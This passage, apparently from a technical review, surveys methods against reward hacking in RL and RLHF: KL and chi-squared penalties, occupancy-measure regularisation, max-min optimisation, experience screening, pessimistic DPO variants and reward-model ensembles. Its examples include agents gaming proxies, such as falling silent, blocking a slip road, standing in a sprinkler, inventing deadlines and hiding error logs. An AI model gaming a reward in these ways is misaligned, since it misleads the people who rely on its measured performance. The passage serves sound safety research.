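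No real language model is an ideal imitator, so they looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open model that was close to the state of the art. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

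With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which gave the agent half of the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because once the conversation had fallen silent, the base policy also assigned more probability to silence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the untrained base policy above the 10-nat agents in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agents in 89%.

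A KL divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. In longer episodes with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as common, although the average divergence per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total divergence over a whole episode. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because silence is a simple behaviour but the agent did not reach it by recognising and planning for an unprecedented event.

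The proposed remedy is to use a *pessimistic imitator* as the base policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If there are two possible actions, and three models give the first a probability of 60%, 70% and 90% and the second 40%, 30% and 10%, the imitator uses 60% and 10%. With the remaining 30% probability, it asks a person for help. As long as the set contains the correct model, the imitator never overestimates how likely the trusted person is to take an action. A limit on KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person, and an action the person would never take still has zero probability.

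This approach takes human time, because the agent has to stop for help whenever the plausible models disagree too much. It needs less help over time, but the decline may be slow. A system that stays close to human behaviour also can't make full use of abilities beyond it. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a real language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might serve as a rough substitute, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

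## Penalising departures into unfamiliar situations

Limiting how far a chatbot's answers can drift from the base policy's works well enough when the system gives only one answer. But an agent that acts hundreds of times also changes the situations it will face later. Slightly different actions can lead it into situations the base policy almost never reached, where a proxy that was accurate about the base policy's behaviour may be badly wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations as well as for taking unfamiliar actions.

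### Small changes that add up

Their penalty compares the occupancy measures of the two policies. If $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average reward, however rewards are assigned to situations and actions.

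To illustrate the problem, Laidlaw and colleagues use a program that gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. A policy trained on the proxy tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Each dose looks ordinary, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

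A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose doses don't depend on the glucose level and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit, with a mean of 10 units under the base policy and 9.8 under the new one. The KL divergence is only 0.02 per dose, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.04. But after 200 doses, a patient on the new policy has received 40 units less on average. That is 2.8 standard deviations below the base policy's average total, and the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions of the total is about 3,000.

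Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average difference in action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. This holds for KL, chi-squared and the whole family of similar divergences, however the designer scales them. In their example, an agent can slip from a good situation into a permanently bad one that the proxy prefers. Suppose the base policy slips with probability 1 in 1,000 per step and the new policy with probability 2 in 1,000. With $\gamma=0.999$, the share of discounted time spent in the bad situation rises from a half to two thirds, yet the KL divergence between the action probabilities is about 0.0004.

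Cohen and colleagues recommend adding up the KL divergence over the whole episode, which would avoid this construction. The discounted total is never smaller than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. But the total also includes harmless differences, such as taking a different route to the same place. For text the two quantities are equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial answer. When a chatbot answers a single question, comparing occupancy measures is the same as comparing answers, whichever of these divergences is used. The distinction matters for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

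### A proxy that fits ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy with some typical behaviour in mind. In one of the simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues use, a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is a short commute for everyone, and the proxy is the average speed. As long as people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

To make this precise, subtract from the true reward its average under the base policy and divide by its standard deviation there. Call the result $z(s,a)$, and call the proxy treated in the same way $\hat z(s,a)$. The proxy is *r-correlated* if

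$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}[z\,\hat z]=r>0.$$

In this section, $r$ denotes a correlation, not a reward. The definition allows the proxy to be very wrong about behaviour that the base policy hardly ever shows. In the traffic simulator, an automated car can stop permanently on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely and the average speed rises, but the cars behind the stopped car are stuck. This is reward hacking because the true reward falls below the base policy's.

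A learned reward model can also meet the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9.

### From a correlation to a guarantee

The correlation leads to a bound on the true reward. Split the normalised proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder:

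$$\hat z=r\,z+e.$$

Under the base policy, the remainder $e$ averages zero, is uncorrelated with $z$ and has variance $1-r^2$. Now let $\Delta$ be the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, and $\hat\Delta$ its gain in the proxy, each in standard deviations. Averaging over the new policy's behaviour gives

$$\hat\Delta=r\,\Delta+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e].$$

The proxy gain misleads the designer to the extent that the new policy seeks out situations where $e$ is high. To limit this, write $w=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}$ for the ratio of the two occupancy measures. Its average under the base policy is 1 and its variance is the chi-squared divergence. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a covariance is at most the product of the standard deviations, then gives

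$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}[(w-1)\,e]\le\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

Rearranging produces Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues:

$$\Delta\ge\frac1r\left(\hat\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

A designer who knows $r$ can optimise the right-hand side, because it doesn't contain the true reward. This amounts to maximising the proxy's average minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. For a correlation of 0.8, $\lambda$ is 0.6 standard deviations, and for a correlation of 0.95 it is 0.31.

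### A larger guarantee from the same information

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the worst true reward among all those that have a correlation of $r$ with the proxy. Their bound follows from the opposite split, $z=r\,\hat z+f$, where the remainder $f$ is uncorrelated with the proxy and again has variance $1-r^2$. Averaging over the new policy's behaviour gives

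$$\Delta=r\,\hat\Delta+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[f].$$

The new policy favours some situations simply because the proxy is high there. That part of $w$ can't change the average of $f$, since $f$ is uncorrelated with the proxy. It accounts for $\hat\Delta^2$ of the variance of $w$ and leaves $\chi^2-\hat\Delta^2$, so

$$\Delta\ge r\,\hat\Delta-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\hat\Delta^2}.$$

These three numbers alone cannot give a larger guarantee, because the worst reward reaches the bound exactly. That reward is low wherever the new policy goes more often than pursuing the proxy would explain. The table compares the two bounds for $r=0.8$ and a proxy gain of 0.5 standard deviations.

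| Chi-squared | True gain guaranteed by Theorem 5.1 | True gain guaranteed by the max-min bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.125 | −0.12 |
| 4 | −0.88 | −0.76 |

A proxy gain of 0.5 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 0.25, so the top row is the best case. The bounds reach zero together, and not by coincidence. Both are positive exactly when

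$$\chi^2<\frac{\hat\Delta^2}{1-r^2}.$$

A designer who only wants to know whether a policy improves on the base policy will therefore get the same answer from either bound. Which policy is best can still depend on the bound used. For a policy with a proxy gain of 0.78 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.81, Theorem 5.1 gives a guarantee of 0.30, which is better than the top row's 0.25. The max-min bound gives the same policy a guarantee of 0.35, which is worse than the top row's 0.40.

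The condition also shows how good a proxy the methods in the previous section need. For a single question with normally distributed scores, best-of-16 is certain to improve on the base policy if the correlation is above about 0.76. The quantiliser on the top sixteenth needs a correlation of 0.86. The KL-penalised policy with the same KL divergence as that quantiliser needs 0.99, because its chi-squared divergence is 255.

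### Where the bounds give no help

Both bounds assume that the new policy only does things that the base policy sometimes does. A correlation measured on the base policy's behaviour gives no information about situations that the base policy never reaches, and the chi-squared divergence is infinite if the new policy reaches them. The bounds therefore give no guarantee for a strategy that the base policy never uses, however good it is.

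Even among familiar situations the bounds may miss a large improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such a case for every correlation between 0 and 1. With $r=0.5$, it could describe a chatbot that meets three equally common cases:

| Case | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Question about grants, full answer | 1 | 1 |
| Question about grants, vague answer | −1 | 0 |
| Question about the campus, always the same answer | 0 | −1 |

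If the chatbot started answering every question about grants in full, the true reward would rise by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.41. But Theorem 5.1 guarantees only −0.60, and the max-min bound only −0.41. Every other change the chatbot could make also has a negative guarantee, so optimising either bound would leave the policy unchanged, which does no harm but gives up the whole improvement.

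### Estimating how unfamiliar the behaviour is

Nobody can compute the occupancy measure of a complicated agent exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratios in an algorithm called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record what each does.
2. Train a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell from a situation and an action which policy produced them. If a well-trained discriminator gives a 90% chance to the new policy, that policy reaches the pair nine times as often as the base policy.
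3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence from the average ratio.
4. Subtract from each proxy reward an amount proportional to the ratio, and update the policy on what is left.

In the glucose simulator, the discriminator's estimates were close to the correct ratios. But chi-squared depends heavily on rare, very large ratios, which made training unstable. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore capped the deduction and left out the most extreme 1% of ratios at each end when they estimated the divergence. This estimate could miss an exploit that takes up 0.5% of the agent's steps, so it is a poor basis for checking the bound.

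They tested the method in the traffic and glucose environments and three others: a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF. In the tomato grid, the robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. In RLHF, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

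| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | (same penalty) | (not tried) |

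Optimising the proxy without a penalty produced a policy far worse than the base policy in every environment. The occupancy penalty prevented this and brought a real improvement over the base policy, although it missed most of the possible gain in the pandemic simulator. Penalising actions hardly improved on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators.

In RLHF, the choice is which divergence to penalise. An ordinary KL penalty reached 16.81, close to the 16.94 for chi-squared. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models with the base policy, it preferred the chi-squared model 52.8% of the time and the KL model 51.5%. The two penalties differed more in reliability. The worst of the five chi-squared runs won 52.0% of its comparisons, while the worst KL run won 11.9%.

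### Who chooses the weight

These results all use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. A real designer can't choose the weight that way, because they don't know the true reward. In the glucose simulator, only three of the seven weights tested for the chi-squared occupancy penalty beat the base policy. By the formula for $\lambda$, those three correspond to correlations between about 0.87 and 0.995, so the designer would need a good estimate of $r$, which is hard to get (a later section deals with this).

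Choosing a very large weight to be safe didn't work either. The largest weight tested on glucose gave a true reward of −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. In theory, that weight is large enough for any positive correlation, so a policy that maximised the penalised objective could not have done worse than the base policy. Presumably the problem was in the training or the estimated divergence. The guarantee covers only the exact optimum, so a developer has to test the policy the algorithm produces.

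In RLHF, policies trained with a chi-squared penalty beat the base policy across a hundredfold range of penalty weights, compared with only about a threefold range for KL. This wider range is probably a better reason to prefer chi-squared than the small difference between the best scores. It also fits the earlier result that a KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Huang and colleagues use chi-squared for a related purpose, training on a fixed set of comparisons.

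### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues turned their bound into a training method, *max-min policy optimisation*, and compared it with ORPO in the same five environments. They point out that ORPO's published weights depended on the true reward. For their own method, they tried several values of the correlation $r$ and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. This gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for both tomatoes and RLHF. A real designer could choose $r$ the same way, but the worst cases at 0.3 and 0.9 are very different, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear which one matters.

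Max-min had better worst-case returns than ORPO, as expected, because it maximises them. It also stayed competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues then ran a broader test on the traffic and pandemic simulators. For each of several correlations, they drew 1,000 reward functions that fitted the proxy equally well and scored every policy on all of them. Max-min had the highest average and the least variation over a wide range of correlations. The methods' averages moved closer together as the correlation fell, because a weak proxy gives any method little information about the true reward.

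ORPO was weak partly because its original version updated the discriminator only a few times per round. It therefore underestimated how unfamiliar some behaviour was, and the trained policies still visited situations that the base policy never reached. With more updates, policies trained with ORPO made far fewer such visits and had better worst-case returns. But estimating the ratios accurately takes a lot of data. In the error bound that Liu and colleagues prove, the term that depends on sample size shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes sixteen times as much data.

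The worst-case returns also leave out any run that reached a situation unknown to the base policy. Liu and colleagues report how common these situations were, but no correlation limits how bad they could be. The researchers found no such situations in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but say the discriminator may have missed them.

A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time, with unknown, non-negative weights. This rules out many implausible rewards, and the designer can see from the worst-case weights which feature the policy is most likely to sacrifice. The variant did best when the assumed features were correct. When the test used features missing from training, its results got worse, while those of the general method hardly changed.

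### When no penalty weight works

All these methods need a penalty weight that prevents the hack but still allows the good policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested whether such a weight exists by comparing three policies in each of four grid games. The *frozen* policy learned in a safe version of the game, without the loophole, and then stopped learning. The *hacking* policy learned from the proxy in the full game, and the *good* policy learned from the true reward.

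Let $J_F$, $J_H$ and $J_G$ be the average proxy rewards of the frozen, hacking and good policies, and let $D_H$ and $D_G$ be the divergences of the hacking and good policies from the frozen one. With weight $\lambda$, the good policy ranks above the frozen one if $J_G-\lambda D_G>J_F$. It ranks above the hack if $J_G-\lambda D_G>J_H-\lambda D_H$. When the hack is further from the frozen policy than the good policy is, both hold if

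$$\frac{J_H-J_G}{D_H-D_G}<\lambda<\frac{J_G-J_F}{D_G}.$$

Suppose the frozen, good and hacking policies have proxy rewards of 10, 14 and 20, and the good policy has a divergence of 2. If the hack has a divergence of 8, any penalty weight between 1 and 2 makes the good policy score highest. If the hack's divergence is 3, no weight does, because it would have to be above 6 for the good policy to beat the hack and below 2 for it to beat the frozen policy. In general, if the hack has the higher proxy reward, a suitable weight exists only if the good policy gains more proxy reward per unit of divergence than the hack does. The penalty can therefore fail when a hack gains a lot of proxy reward while staying close to familiar behaviour.

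Opryshko and colleagues repeated the comparison for ten training runs, two divergences and two ways of adding randomness to the policies. The table shows how often a suitable weight existed.

| Randomness and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
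| 5% random actions, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random actions, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

These results differ from ORPO's success in a similar tomato game, but the base policies were also very different. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so a better policy was close to it. The frozen policy had not been trained on the full game. The test also covers only three policies, and a penalised agent might find a fourth that is safe and somewhat better than the frozen one. The finding is consistent with Theorem 5.1, which guarantees only that the resulting policy will be no worse than the base policy, but it suggests that this guarantee may be of little use when the base policy is far from good behaviour.

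### Screening experience instead

Opryshko and colleagues propose dropping the penalty and instead controlling which experiences the agent learns from. Their method, *modification-considering value learning*, first trains a reward model and an estimate of long-term value on data that contain no hacking. Whenever the reward from a new experience differs from the reward model's prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it, and scores the behaviour of both with the current reward model and value estimate. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

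In the Box Moving game, the agent should push a box upwards, but pressing a certain cell earns a false bonus of 5 and moves the box down. A copy of the agent that learns from the bonus presses the cell repeatedly. The current reward model, which hasn't been trained on the bonus, gives this behaviour a low score, so the agent discards the experience. When the bonus comes from a cell that doesn't interfere with the box, the agent accepts it and learns the best policy.

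If the scores are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, the method is guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$ compared with the other copy, and to accept any that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. This guarantee applies to each decision separately. An agent that accepts thousands of experiences could lose a little each time, and the theorem doesn't limit the total loss.

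In the four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, the method did about as well as training on the true reward, while the ordinary learners hacked the reward. The clean data may explain much of this result. Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing the reward model after its initial training and letting the agent learn from it without screening. This simpler method matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in the Absent Supervisor game, where the frozen model was wrong about a shortcut that the agent should avoid. A developer with clean data should probably try the frozen model first and add screening only if it fails.

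Screening took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training on the robot tasks. It also requires data free of hacking. For the robots, this data came from random behaviour, but getting it for the grid games required building a special safe version of each one. To score the two copies, the method has to predict what each would do. All the experiments used the true simulator for this except one test in Box Moving, where a learned model of the game worked equally well. In Absent Supervisor, screening became less reliable when the number of supervisors on the screen rose from one to ten, a purely visual change.

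The method also can't correct a mistake the reward model has already learned. Opryshko and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an agent repeatedly collects bonuses instead of finishing the race. If the reward model learned from the clean data to reward those bonuses, the copy that circles to collect them would score higher, and the agent would keep the experience.

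## Optimising a cautious estimate of the reward

Most of the methods in the last two sections discourage unfamiliar behaviour to the same degree whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. A developer can instead lower the reward for any answer whose value is uncertain given the feedback. This approach, called *pessimism*, addresses gaps in coverage, where the data contain too little of what the trained policy will do.

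### Scoring each policy by its worst case

Pessimism takes four steps. The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons as usual, then forms the set $\mathcal R$ of all reward functions that explain the comparisons nearly as well as the fitted one. Each policy gets the lowest average reward that any function in the set would give it, and the developer chooses the policy for which this lowest average is highest:

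$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r].$$

The max-min method in the previous section does the same with the set of rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy.

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, use a very simple set, which contains every reward function that is within a radius $\kappa(y)$ of the estimate $\hat r(y)$ for each answer $y$. An answer's worst-case reward is then $\hat r(y)-\kappa(y)$. The radius is small when many comparisons connect the answer to the others, directly or through intermediate answers.

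In the earlier deadline example, the reward model gave 1 to the correct deadline, 0.5 to an answer with no deadline and 2.5 to an invented deadline, whose true value was 0. Suppose there are many comparisons involving the first two answers and hardly any involving the third, so that the radii are 0.1, 0.1 and 2.5. Subtracting each radius from its reward gives worst cases of 0.9, 0.4 and 0, so the correct deadline now has the highest score.

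Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, this correction multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{-\kappa(y)/\beta}$ before rescaling, so a developer can apply it to a policy that has already finished training. In a grid game with risky and safe actions, Ahmed and colleagues raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and cut violations of the game's constraints by 73%. A related correction to a small language model did not change its 58% accuracy at predicting preferences, so there is little evidence that such corrections help with text.

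### Why only one policy needs good coverage

Let $V(\pi)$ be the lowest average reward that the set allows for policy $\pi$. If the true reward is in the set, $V(\pi)$ can't exceed $J(\pi)$. The chosen policy $\hat\pi$ has the highest $V$, so for any comparison policy $\pi_c$,

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ V(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ V(\pi_c),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi_c)-V(\pi_c).$$

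The right-hand side depends only on how much the worst case underrates the comparison policy, so the bound is unaffected even if the reward model is badly wrong about invented deadlines.

Ordinary maximisation has no such protection. Its regret is at most the amount by which the reward model underrates $\pi_c$ plus the amount by which it overrates $\hat\pi$, and training tends to select a policy that the reward model overrates. To keep the second amount small, the data must cover every policy that training might select. Without that coverage, one rare and overrated answer can ruin the policy, as in the result from Fluri and colleagues.

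Let $C(\pi)$ be the coverage measure that Huang and colleagues use, the average probability ratio, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. By the bound in the opening section, the average error on a policy's answers is at most $\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ times the root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers. That error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The typical bound is therefore

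$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ K\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi_c)}{n}},$$

where $K$ depends on the range of the rewards and the number of candidate policies, and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a numerical constant.

Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. The number of labels needed is also proportional to coverage, so a lower coverage is better. If the base policy gives the correct deadline 40% of the time, a policy that always gives it has a coverage of 2.5. If the base policy gives an even better answer only once in 10,000 times, a policy that always gives that answer has a coverage of 10,000, and matching that policy to the same accuracy takes 4,000 times as many labels. The base policy's own coverage is 1, the lowest possible value, so with enough data a pessimistic policy can't fall far below the base policy.

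The factor $K$ can be very large. In the bound from Huang and colleagues, it contains $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. This term is about 7 for $R=1$ and 22,000 for $R=5$. Its growth reflects the earlier point that choices reveal little about large differences in value. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) notes a conjecture that some exponential factor is unavoidable when the developer can't collect new comparisons. The bound is therefore useful for judging how the number of labels needed grows, but not for deciding how many to buy.

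The argument also assumes that the set contains the true reward. Pessimism protects against having too few comparisons, but it doesn't help if the comparisons leave something out. For example, if evaluators never learn about a student's later debt, their comparisons fit a reward that ignores debt, and more data will shrink the set around that reward.

### Turning the worst case into a training loss

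Nobody can search through all plausible rewards for every policy a language model could follow. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, solved a simpler case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The plausible weights then form an ellipsoid around the estimated weights, which makes the worst case easy to compute. Huang and colleagues report that this method's regret depends on the number of features and how well the data cover the comparison policy, while ordinary RLHF and DPO need data that cover every policy. The result doesn't carry over directly to a large language model.

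Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the fixed set with an adversary. For each policy, the adversary may choose any reward function in a broad class, but it pays for fitting the comparisons badly. It minimises

$$\mathcal L(r)+\eta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r]\right),$$

where $\mathcal L(r)$ is the usual loss on the comparisons, $\eta$ sets the degree of caution and $\pi_b$ is a fixed baseline policy. The baseline is there because comparisons determine only differences in reward. The developer then looks for the policy that does best against this adversary, less a KL penalty of weight $\beta$.

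This looks hard to compute, but under certain conditions the developer can let the adversary choose the reward before the policy responds to it. The best response to a reward $r$ then satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

and its penalised value is $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels $\log Z(x)$, which leaves the loss

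$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}\left[-\log\pi(y|x)\right].$$

The added term is an ordinary supervised training loss on answers from the baseline. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the dataset's preferred answers as the baseline answers.

Their smallest example has three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which $a$ beats $b$. The base policy gives $a$ and $b$ 45% of the time each and $c$ 10%. DPO drives the probability of $b$ to zero but does not determine how the rest is split between $a$ and $c$, so it may give the worthless $c$ half of the time. The supervised term rewards a high probability for $a$ and so removes $c$ completely.

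The guarantee assumes that the true reward belongs to the adversary's class and has a known range, and that the data cover the comparison policy. Letting the adversary move first also requires a convexity condition, which holds, for example, for weighted sums of features. Huang and colleagues object that large language models don't meet such conditions, and prove that without convexity the combined loss can fail to give a guarantee based on a single policy's coverage. The extra term may still help in practice without convexity, but the theorem doesn't justify relying on it.

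### A one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues' *chi-squared preference optimisation* uses a different loss that doesn't need convexity. Both it and DPO use the ratio $z(y)=\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)$, the factor by which an answer's probability changes. DPO treats $\beta(\log z(a)-\log z(b))$ as the difference in reward between answers $a$ and $b$ and fits it to the comparisons. Chi-squared preference optimisation replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$ and clips the resulting difference to the range that real rewards could produce.

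The change is equivalent to fitting the same reward model and then penalising the sum of the KL and chi-squared divergences. Under this mixed penalty, an answer can become at most about $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as under the base policy. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 11, compared with 22,000 for a KL penalty alone. The mixed penalty counts as pessimism because the chi-squared divergence measures how much less accurate the reward model may be on the new policy's answers.

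The next table applies three methods with $\beta=0.1$ to the deadline example. The third uses Ahmed and colleagues' correction with the radii given above.

| Answer | Base policy | KL penalty | KL and chi-squared penalty | KL penalty, scores lowered by radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct deadline | 40% | 0.12% | 91.8% | 99.0% |
| No deadline | 59.99% | 0.001% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Invented deadline | 0.01% | 99.88% | 0.15% | 0.000003% |
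| Average true reward | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.995 |

Lowering the scores works best here, but it requires a radius for every answer. The mixed penalty needs only the base policy's probabilities.

The theorem for chi-squared preference optimisation has four main assumptions. The compared answers come from the base policy, people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a bounded reward, the model can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty, and the rewards implied by the candidate policies have a limited range. The developer must also use the comparison policy's coverage, $C$, to choose $\beta$ if the regret bound is to be proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to find the best $\beta$ from data. If the developer doesn't know $C$, the bound is proportional to $C/\sqrt n$, so keeping it the same when $C$ doubles takes four times as many labels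 instead of twice as many. Barla and colleagues point out that the same is true of the adversarial method.

Even the weaker bound is much better than what DPO achieves in some cases. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which DPO's regret falls only as $1/\log n$ for any $\beta$. At these rates, halving the regret reached with 1,000 comparisons would take about 4,000 comparisons with their method and about a million with DPO.

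They also ran a preliminary test on summarising online posts. With common settings ($\beta=0.05$ and one pass through the data), the two methods were almost level, with win rates of 56.5% and 55.8%. After four passes, the rates fell to 48.0% for the new method and 38.0% for DPO. With $\beta=0.005$, the new method stayed between 50% and 53%, while DPO fell from 14.7% after one pass to 0.5% after four. So the new method still overoptimises, but bad settings harm it much less than they harm DPO.

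### Using disagreement between reward models

A developer who can't compute a radius for each answer can train several reward models and see how far they disagree. Suppose that three models score two answers as follows:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ranking by the mean favours B because of one very high score, while ranking by the minimum favours A. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) tested both rules and a compromise that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. They used a large reward model as the true objective and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking.

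Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula. Suppose an adversary may put more weight on the models with low scores, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence from equal weights. With $m$ models, the resulting score is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary has to keep the weights equal and the score is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the formula gives exactly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. For answers A and B the scores are:

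| $\beta$ | A, full formula | B, full formula | B, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.18 | −12.45 |
| Near zero | 0.90 | 0.10 | No lower limit |

The variance rule can push B's score far below 0.1, although no model scored it that low, because the rule treats the one high score as a sign that equally extreme low scores are possible. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend it for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score when $\beta$ is small. The variance is also a rough estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

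Their formula gives a default size for the variance penalty if the developer reuses the $\beta$ from the KL penalty on the policy. But they acknowledge that the two penalties serve different purposes and needn't have the same coefficient. The paper reports no experiments, so it is an open question whether this default beats a tuned value.

### An error that every model shares

Suppose the three models score another answer, C, at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7, but its true value is 0. The ensemble will choose C under all three rules, because C has the highest mean and the highest minimum, and its variance is as small as A's. Disagreement between the models shows only the part of their error that differs from one model to another.

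Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it when every member had learned to favour the same misleading features of an answer. Hahami and colleagues add that, in the same experiments, the minimum could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

The reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same comparisons. If evaluators can't see the error messages that an assistant discards, a hundred reward models trained on the evaluators' choices will all give high scores to logs that show no errors. Adding more models would make the developer more confident in the scores without making them more accurate.

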